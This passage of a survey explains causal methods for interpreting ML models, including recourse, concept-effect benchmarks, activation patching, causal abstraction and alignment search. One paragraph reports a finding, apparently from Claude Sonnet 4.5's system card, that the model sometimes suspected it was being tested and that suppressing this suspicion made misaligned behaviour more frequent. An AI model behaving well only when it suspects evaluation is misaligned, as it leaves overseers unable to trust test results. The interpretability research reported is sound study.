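Her record gives $U_S = 2 - 2 = 0$. Raising her income to 5 then raises her savings to 2.5. Since $5 + 2 \times 2.5 = 10$, a rise of 1 in income is enough.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) generalises this reasoning into a search for the set of actions that leads to a favourable output with the least effort, rather than for the nearest input with such an output. It treats each action as an intervention and computes its consequences with a structural causal model. Advice that ignores those consequences may involve more than necessary, or something the person cannot do.

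The less demanding advice requires knowledge about the world that the lender's model does not contain. Customer records may show only an association, that savings are usually half of income. Wealthy parents, for example, might help their children into better jobs and also give them money. If that explained the whole pattern, raising the applicant's income by 1 would leave her savings at 2 and her total at 9, and the lender would refuse her again. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) lists the usual assumptions: no hidden common causes, noise that simply adds to each equation, and fully specified equations that a program can invert to recover a person's noise terms. Kaddour and colleagues note that researchers may have to learn the causal model from data, and that assuming no hidden common causes can be unrealistic.

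Holding savings fixed is also an assumption. The advice is safe if savings rise with income, because the applicant would end up above the threshold. But if she had to spend half her savings on moving to a better-paid job, an income of 6 would only bring her back to 8.

### From inputs to concepts

In a restaurant review, the quality of the service is not an input that anyone can set to a new value. It is a concept, which the writer may express in one word, in a story about a 45-minute wait, or not at all. Its effect on a model is the difference between the model's outputs for reviews of the same experience with different service. For a model $f$ and a concept $C$ that changes from $c$ to $c'$, the average effect is

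$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(C = c)]$$

CaCE stands for causal concept effect. The effect for one review $x$ also holds fixed the circumstances $u$ that led to it, meaning the rest of the visit and the person who wrote about it:

$$\text{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(C = c'), U = u] - f(x)$$

Deleting words from a text does not measure the causal effect of a concept such as service. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) includes the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Deleting "rude" leaves "but waiter", and any change in the model's output may come from the broken grammar. Deleting "but rude waiter" leaves a grammatical review that no longer mentions the service, which is different from praising it.

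Comparing the average output for reviews that praise the service with the average for reviews that criticise it does not isolate the effect of the service either. Restaurants with good service may also have better food, so the difference would partly reflect the quality of the food.

One solution is to change the model's internal representation instead of the text. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) do this in *CausaLM* by training a second version of a language model such as BERT with an extra, adversarial task. A classifier learns to predict the concept from the model's internal vectors, and training adjusts the vectors until the classifier fails. Other tasks, chosen from a causal graph, preserve information about concepts that often occur with the first one. The estimated effect is the difference in output between the classifier being explained, which uses the original vectors, and one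 that uses the new vectors. CausaLM can therefore estimate the effect of removing information about the service, but not the effect of changing bad service to good.

### Testing the estimates on edited reviews

Researchers need to know the true effects to check such estimates. Abraham and colleagues approximated them by paying people to edit 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The workers made the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent, and left the rest of each review alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled every text for each of the four concepts and gave it one to five stars. The majority label matched the intended change in 99% of the edits.

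The difference between a model's outputs for two versions of a review serves as the true effect. When the comments on food changed from negative to positive, people's ratings rose by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected BERT's ratings more than people's.

Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with two baselines. The simple baseline, called Approx, finds another real review whose four concept labels match those the edited review should have, and estimates the effect as the difference between the model's outputs for the original review and this match. The table gives errors for the five-star BERT classifier, where lower is better. The direction error compares only the directions of the true and estimated effects, the size error compares only their sizes, and the combined error is the Euclidean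 distance between them.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | difference of two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Approx | a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | linear model of the outputs, using all four concepts | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
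| TCAV | slope along a concept's direction inside the network | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values for concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | retrained vectors without the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | removal of the directions that reveal the concept | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Approx had by far the smallest size error, and only INLP did slightly better on direction. S-Learner, which is almost as simple, had the lowest combined error. CausaLM was better than random guessing on direction but not on size. TCAV's directions were no better than chance.

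The comparison was uneven because Approx and S-Learner had access to the concept's new value and to predicted labels for all four concepts, while CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither. This accounts for some of the errors, but another customer's review would still give a more accurate estimate of the effect of better service than most of the specialised methods.

The edits are only approximate. In 176 pairs, two edits of the same review were made with the same goal, and the ratings in most of these pairs differed by no more than one star. A one-star difference is small for a single review, but it is as large as the average effect of changing the service from bad to good.

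### Letting a language model write the other text

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses approximate counterfactual texts to train a second network that mimics the original model's behaviour on real and changed inputs. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, point out that this method requires a new explainer for every model. They instead ask a language model to generate counterfactuals by rewriting the input text.

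The prompt depends on a causal graph. It instructs the language model to change the service and hold fixed any concept that influences both the service and the outcome (a confounder). Concepts through which the service affects the outcome (mediators) may change. On CEBaB, this approach gave better estimates than matching with real reviews. Gat and colleagues also trained a matching method on generated texts. This method is up to 1,000 times faster because it needs no language model once trained.

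They also propose a minimum standard called order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank one concept above another only if the first concept's true effect is larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, whereas any method that uses only observed data can fail it if there is a hidden common cause. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactual texts produce the right output on average, which is hard to achieve in practice.

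*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) built a harder test by generating the original texts from structural causal models. In its CV-screening dataset, equations with random noise set an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other properties. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, a persona and a template taken from real statements. To create a counterfactual, a program changes the gender, recomputes everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write a new statement with the same noise, persona and template. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so any other differences between the two statements result from the change in gender. Two other datasets cover disease detection and violence against nurses.

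The table shows average results across five models and separate results for GPT-4o, which was also one of the models being explained. The order score measures how often the method gets the sign of the difference right when comparing two concept changes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error, all models | Order score, all models | Error, GPT-4o | Order score, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
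| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Rewriting did best on CEBaB but worst of these methods on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well on CEBaB because people wrote those counterfactuals, and a language model edits short reviews much as people do. In LIBERTy, changing gender also has to change education and experience according to the equations. Matching may have an advantage on LIBERTy because its candidates come from the same equations and text generator as the correct answers. The best method explained DeBERTa, a small network trained on the same task, much better (an order score of 0.88) than it explained GPT-4o.

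Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to a change in a concept. They report that race, gender and age had less effect on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, the two models not trained on the data. They attribute this to developers' bias-reduction training, but did not test that explanation. For violence against nurses, however, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o than on any other model (0.72, against 0.22 to 0.69). All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

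When the model's output is itself a long text, chance becomes part of the problem, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the language model as a set of structural equations. In one such equation, which *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also describes, the next token is the one with the highest sum of logit $z_v$ and random noise $U_v$:

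$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,(z_v + U_v)$$

A program can infer noise that fits the text the model wrote, change the prompt or the network, and generate new text with the same noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals* notes that this always makes the original token more likely than it would otherwise be under the new prompt, which may be undesirable if the new prompt calls for different words. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defends the simpler approach of running the new prompt many times and reporting the distribution of outputs.

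Concept effects can also help check a model's own explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that the concepts it mentions most often are those with the largest effects on the answer.

### Wrong graphs and leaky edits

Every estimate of a concept's effect depends on which other variables are allowed to change. In LIBERTy's CV data, gender affects an applicant's quality label only through properties such as education and work experience. Someone who mistakes these for confounders and holds them fixed will find that gender has no effect on the label, although it has one under the dataset's equations. This result would be correct for the direct effect but wrong for the total effect, and the mistake could not be detected from the edited texts.

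Even with the right graph, an edit can change more than the concept it targets. One pair of edits in CEBaB reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The benchmark labels this as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, and the rating rises from one star to five. But the edit reversed the writer's whole opinion, so most of the four-star increase probably isn't due to ambiance.

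In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) find that simple estimates of a text's effects are significantly biased because changing one property of a text tends to change others. They correct for this bias by statistically removing the part that the other properties account for.

Some models also change some of their answers after almost any edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When one sentence was paraphrased instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

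Yang and colleagues compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. They applied this comparison to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and about six would be significant by chance at an uncorrected 5% threshold.

Even if gender swaps and paraphrases change answers at similar rates, gender may still have an effect, because gender swaps might push answers consistently in one direction while paraphrases push them in all directions. Counting changed answers also misses shifts that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in its probability from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities and test whether they shift in a consistent direction. With these tests, they found a small but clear gender bias in a different task, predicting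 people's occupations from short biographies.

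## How is a causal model of the network's internal computation tested?

Swapping the gender in a biography can show that gender affects a classifier's prediction, but not which part of the network transmits the effect. To find that out, researchers change numbers inside the network while it runs, though the results are hard to interpret.

### Tracing an effect to one internal state

Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. For example, a drug might prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they replaced "nurse"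 with "man" and measured how much of the change in the relative probabilities passed through a given neuron or attention head.

Let $u$ be the original prompt, $u'$ the changed one, and $z(u)$ the value of the neuron when the network reads $u$. Let $y(u, z)$ be the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" when the network reads $u$ with the neuron set to $z$. The three effects are:

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(u', z(u'))}{y(u, z(u))} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(u', z(u))}{y(u, z(u))} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(u, z(u'))}{y(u, z(u))} - 1$$

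Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio is 0.1 for "nurse" and 2 for "man", so the total effect is 19. Copying the neuron's value from the "man" run into the "nurse" run raises the ratio to 0.3, an indirect effect of 2. Holding the neuron at its "nurse" value during the "man" run gives a ratio of 1.2, a direct effect of 11. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to 19 because the neuron's effect depends on the rest of the network. Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects in GPT-2 were concentrated in a small part of the network.

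Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies a state from one run of the network into another. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and saves one internal state, which can be a single number or a whole vector. They then run the network on a base input, replace the corresponding state with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute. If the output moves towards the source's output, the state carries information that differs between the two inputs, and later layers use it.

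It matters whether the network uses a state, because a state can carry information that the network ignores. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One unit holds $a + b$, another holds $c$, and a third holds the complete sum, but the output depends only on the third. A probe, which is a model trained to read information from internal states, would find $a + b$ in the first unit without error, even though replacing that unit's value would never change the output.

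A large indirect effect from patching doesn't show which property a neuron responds to. "Nurse" and "man," for example, differ in gender, in whether they name an occupation, and in how common they are, and the neuron could be responding to any of these. To find out which, the experimenter has to state what the neuron carries and predict the results of many different swaps.

### Testing a model of addition

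Geiger and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three steps: propose a small causal model, align its variables with parts of the network, and check that matching interventions have matching effects. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis about how it does this is

$$S := a + b, \qquad \text{output} := S + c$$

A rival hypothesis is that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first and then adds $a$. Both causal models give the right sum for every input, so ordinary test questions cannot distinguish them.

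The alignment assigns $S$ to a site in the network, for example a group of units in the second layer. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7), then in the causal model $S$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Changing $S$ from 3 to 9 in the base and leaving $c$ at 3 gives an output of 12. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network by copying the state of the chosen site from the source run into the base run.

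If the output is 12, the hypothesis passes this trial. But if the site holds $b + c$, the swap brings in $5 + 7 = 12$, the network adds the base's $a = 1$ to output 13, and the hypothesis fails.

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 13 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 16 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

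The last column shows why one trial is not enough. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so replacing the sum of any two adds 6, and the rival hypotheses give the same answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the causal model and the network give the same output. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9 and the site holds $b + c$, the false hypothesis that it holds $a + b$ predicts the output correctly in only 6.7% of trials, when $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount from base to source. With a yes-or-no output, however, a false hypothesis can easily be right half the time. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be strong evidence of some match between model and network in the digit example, but almost no evidence when the output is yes or no.

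### The definition

Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the causal model. An alignment gives each variable of $\mathcal{H}$ its own set of numbers in the network and a function $\tau$ that translates their values into values of the variable. No number belongs to two variables, and some may belong to none. $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{N}$ under this alignment if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ that $\tau$ can translate,

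$$\tau\bigl(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\bigr) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

The experimenter intervenes in the network and translates the result into the causal model's terms. The experimenter also translates the input and the intervention into those terms, then runs the causal model on them. The two results must match.

The translation of the inputs and outputs is known in advance, but nobody knows beforehand which pattern of activity means "$S = 9$". Interchange interventions get around this by treating whatever state the site takes on input (4, 5, 7) as the network's way of representing 9. For a variable $X$ aligned with a site $L$, and $n$ possible inputs, the accuracy is

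$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\Bigl[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \tau\bigl(\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ the source, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out, this reduces to ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same input. They also note that two inputs can produce the same state at the site although the causal model gives $X$ different values for them. In that case the alignment is simply wrong.

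Their worked example uses a task with four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The causal model has one variable for whether each pair matches, and it compares the two variables. For the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match. Copying only the value of that first variable into the base makes both variables "unmatched", so the answer becomes "true".

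With three kinds of shape, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source, so every pair can be tested. A network with hand-set weights passed the test on every pair, and passed all the trials that replaced both variables at once. The causal model is much simpler than this network because it leaves out some units, combines groups of others into single variables, and reduces many numerical values to "match" and "no match".

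### A partial fit in BERT

Geiger and colleagues (2021) tested the procedure on networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, with pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A program can solve this task by comparing matching phrases, from single words up to the whole sentence. A BERT classifier answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network, answered 46.3% correctly.

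Geiger and colleagues hypothesized that BERT also works out how matching phrases are related and uses this to decide how the sentences are related. They tested 14 such intermediate variables separately, each at many sites in 11 of BERT's layers. For every site, they took 1,000 examples and tried all one million ordered pairs.

No variable fitted perfectly, so the researchers looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between any two members gave the predicted answer in both directions. They also required at least one swap in the set to change the output, because otherwise a site with no effect on the output could pass on pairs whose answer should stay the same. BERT had a sizeable set for almost every variable, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. The best site for the relation between the two object phrases, for example, was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the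 first sentence. Probes found information about that relation at nearly every site tested, but the swaps worked at only a few.

Two features of the study weaken the result. Choosing the largest set of examples on which a hypothesis works, after seeing the results, makes the fit look better than it would on new examples. BERT was also trained on the intermediate relations through labelled pairs of phrases, and without those pairs its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The study is therefore poor evidence that networks discover such a structure without this training, although the LSTM had the same training and did not learn the structure.

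### Training a network to follow the causal model

If a network can fail an interchange test, the failure can also serve as a training signal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. Alongside its normal task, the network practises giving the answers that the causal model gives after a swap:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Bigl(\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b),\; \mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\Bigr)$$

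Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The weights below the swapped site receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run. The method is also neuro-symbolic because it builds an explicit program into a network.

A tiny network for "p and q" shows what the training corrects. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

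and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. It gets all four inputs right. The causal model aligns $h_1$ with $p$ and $h_2$ with $q$. Now take "p false, q true" as the base and "p true, q false" as the source, and swap $p$. The causal model has two true values and answers "true". The network has $h_1 = 0.45$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.5$ from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". Over both variables, 6 of the 32 possible swaps go wrong, which gives a network with perfect answers an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap was enough to correct all six.

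A larger test used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. In the test pictures, digits appeared in positions they had never occupied during training.

| Training | Correct test answers | Interchange intervention accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus naming the digit in each quarter | 0% | 20.5% |
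| Extra pictures made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus naming digits | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Most of the gain came from swaps between different quarters of the grid. These swaps gave later layers a digit's internal state in a position where that digit never appeared in the training pictures. When swaps stayed within one quarter, only 0.1% of test answers were correct. The extra pictures also put digits in new positions, which explains why they did nearly as well.

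On the sentence task from the 2021 study, extra training sentences gave almost perfect answers but very low interchange intervention accuracy. A network can therefore learn the task without learning the structure the researcher had in mind. Interchange intervention training brought both measures close to 100% when the aligned site was in BERT's sixth layer or later. It was less successful on a navigation task. When the target lay in a direction that had not occurred in training, even the best version got the exact sequence of moves right only 14.7% of the time.

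### Variables spread over many neurons

So far each variable had its own group of neurons. But a network may spread two variables over the same neurons, just as a map rotated by 20 degrees still contains north and east, though neither runs along an edge of the paper. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give another "p and q" network as an example:

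$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

It outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is right for all four inputs. With "p false, q true" as the base and "both true" as the source, replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$ and the output "false", although the causal model predicts "true". Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees recovers $p$ and $q$ exactly. Swapping $p$ in these rotated coordinates and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of about 1.88 and the output "true".

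Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. With $R$ for the rotation, $P_1$ for the coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ for the rest, the new state is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\bigl(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_s\bigr)$$

Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network's answers after swaps match the causal model's as closely as possible.

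Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a small network trained on the two-pair matching task and to a BERT model that judged sentence pairs differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". For BERT, one causal model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The table gives the best accuracies in the first layer of the small network and the ninth layer of BERT.

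| Causal model | Learned rotation | Closest alignment to whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Small network: both pairs' relations | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Small network: first pair's relation only | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Small network: identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| BERT: negation and word relation | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| BERT: word relation only | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| BERT: identity of first sentence's word | 0.96 | 0.50 |

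In the small network, the causal model based on the identity of the first object clearly failed. In BERT, all three models came close to a perfect score at the same layer, so the score alone was not enough to tell which of them described the computation. A second rotation split BERT's apparent "word relation" into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT therefore seems to have stored the two words separately at this layer rather than the relation between them. Trying to split the small network's relation in the same way gave an accuracy of about 0.5, no better than chance, which suggests that the network really had reduced the two objects to "same" or "different".

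These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that the search used. Reusing that data can make an alignment look much better than it is. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the network trained with swaps within the same quarter had an interchange intervention accuracy of 99.5% on training pictures and 16.9% on test pictures.

### Price checks in a language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that was small even for its time. The original method requires the experimenter to choose how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable, and trying every number is impractical with 4,096 coordinates per token. The extended version learns the number along with the rotation.

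The prompts asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of solving the task:

| Intermediate variables | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
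| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the limits | up to about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Both limits stored as one interval | up to about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses correctly predict the network's answers after swaps about as often as Alpaca gets the task right, which is roughly the best one could expect. They are compatible, since the first is the second with one variable left out. Wu and colleagues call the other two inaccurate, but their scores are nearly halfway from that of a random rotation to Alpaca's own accuracy. These hypotheses may be partly right, or the search may be able to reach such scores with a false hypothesis. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how high the search can score when there is nothing to find.

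A middling score can also mean that a network handles some inputs in one way and the rest in another. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) present a method that assigns different inputs to different simple causal models and can leave some inputs unexplained. In versions of GPT-2 trained on two toy tasks, the combination was more accurate than any single causal model. However, requiring a higher interchange intervention accuracy reduced the number of inputs that the causal models covered. A reported accuracy of 95% is therefore hard to interpret without the share of inputs to which it applies.

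### How many trials are enough?

Nobody can test a language model on every pair of prompts, so the accuracy is estimated from a sample. If an alignment passes all of $n$ independent random trials, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 straight passes would put the rate below about 1%.

This holds only if the experimenter chose the alignment before seeing the trials. Picking the best of 1,000 candidate alignments on the same 300 trials raises the bound to about 3.3%. A learned rotation in Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, too many to correct for by counting candidates, so the experimenter needs fresh trials that were not used in the search. Those trials should also use fresh inputs. A million pairs made from 1,000 sentences use each sentence about 2,000 times, so they are far less informative than a million independent trials.

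The bound covers only inputs like those in the sample. An alignment that works for prices under ten dollars, the only prices in Alpaca's prompts, may fail for prices in the thousands.

### Interventions inside commercial models

Developers also intervene in the models they sell, usually without a complete causal model to test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are directions that tend to be active for a recognisable topic or property. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They hypothesised that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, which amounts to a causal model with the state as its intermediate variable.

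When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento". The two-step hypothesis predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. But the researchers tested a handful of chosen swaps rather than a large sample of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

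Anthropic used a similar technique for a safety question in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes said that it was probably being tested, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Researchers suppressed internal representations related to this suspicion and repeated some of the tests. In some cases, misaligned behaviour became more common. This is evidence that the representations affected behaviour, but weaker evidence that they did so by making the model aware of the test, because they may also encode other information.

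### When a swap opens an unused route

A swap can have the predicted effect even if the swapped direction plays no part in the network's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. For an input $x$, let

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

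The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the direction halfway between the first two units changes the base's hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output would also be 5 if the direction carried $x$. But the swap uses information from a unit that the output ignores to activate a unit that is normally inactive. The third unit, which normally determines the output, stays at 1.

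Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output reveals the mistake. Only the second unit is left, and swapping it replaces 0 with 0, so the effect disappears. More trials would not reveal the mistake, because the original swap works for every base and source. Makelov and colleagues applied this kind of check to GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They found a direction whose strong effect depended on such an unused route, and a direction elsewhere in the model that passed the check.

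In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

The reply gives a reason not to treat every direction with an ignored component as spurious, since a network that spreads a variable over many neurons may well use some that have little influence on the output. But it doesn't remove the basic difficulty, which the arithmetic of the three-unit network demonstrates. A successful swap shows what the network can do with an altered state, and this may differ from what it does with the states that real inputs produce.

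### Maps that can fit anything

A rotation is a fairly restricted way of translating between network and causal model, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation can be any function, however complicated.

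A powerful enough translation can do the computation itself. Suppose a site in the network gives each input its own arbitrary code and adds nothing up. The translation could be a huge lookup table that identifies the base and the source from their codes, calculates $a + b$ for the source, works out what the causal model would answer after the swap, and inserts a code that makes the network give this answer. Every trial would succeed, even though the table did the addition. The table needs different inputs to have different codes and a code that produces each answer, and large networks can easily meet both conditions.

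Sutter and colleagues also show this by experiment. On the task with Mary and John, flexible translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Distributed alignment search shows a milder form of the same problem. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that solved the matching task no better than chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. They take the experiment as a check that the search cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but that conclusion applies only to the small networks, because oversized ones contain enough random structure for even a rotation to raise the accuracy.

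### Several explanations at once

More than one causal model can pass the test, even without an overly powerful translation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit several parts of it. They also tried the opposite strategy, which first isolates a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. Several parts reproduced the behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations.

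The addition example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the chosen site stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate units and the network adds them in one later step. Swapping the direction halfway between the first two units turns the base (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the $a + b$ hypothesis predicts. Swapping the direction halfway between the last two units turns the same base into (1, 5.5, 6.5), and the output is 13, as the $b + c$ hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses would score 100%, even though the network has not added anything yet at this site.

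Each passed test shows that later layers respond to $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, so changing that sum has the predicted effect. But the network may not have computed the sum by this point. One way to check is to test for finer variables at the same site, as in the BERT experiment. Copying only the first unit gives $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, as a causal model with a separate variable for $a$ predicts. The site still distinguishes the numbers, so the network has not yet replaced them with a sum there.

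### What makes a pass informative

Passing the test supports a claim about the network only if the translation is too simple to have solved the task itself. Restricting the translation to a rotation and a few coordinates keeps it simple enough, but assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions. If the network uses a curved or otherwise complicated code, the test will reject a true hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without this restriction. The assumption therefore needs evidence other than high accuracy on the same test.

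Controls can show how much of the score comes from the search. One control runs the same search, with the same number of adjustable parameters, on a network with random weights. Its score is a baseline for what the method achieves when there is no learned computation to find. A second control tests a causal model that computes the same answers in a different way. If this model scores as highly as the favoured one, either the two are compatible, as the one-limit and two-limit models are in Alpaca, or the test cannot distinguish them.

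The swapped states should also resemble states that occur on real inputs. In the three-unit network, the second unit is zero on every input, which alone would have been a warning. This resemblance cannot be an absolute requirement, because combining parts of two runs often creates a state that no single input produces. The swap in the small "p and q" network created such a state, and the resulting failure was still informative.

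When several explanations pass the tests, whether that is a problem depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. A developer who wants to know whether suppressing a representation changes behaviour can accept several explanations that give the same answer. An auditor who certifies that a lender's model uses income only to compare it with a threshold has to rule out the other explanations, including those that make the same predictions for every swap tried so far but a different one for the next applicant.

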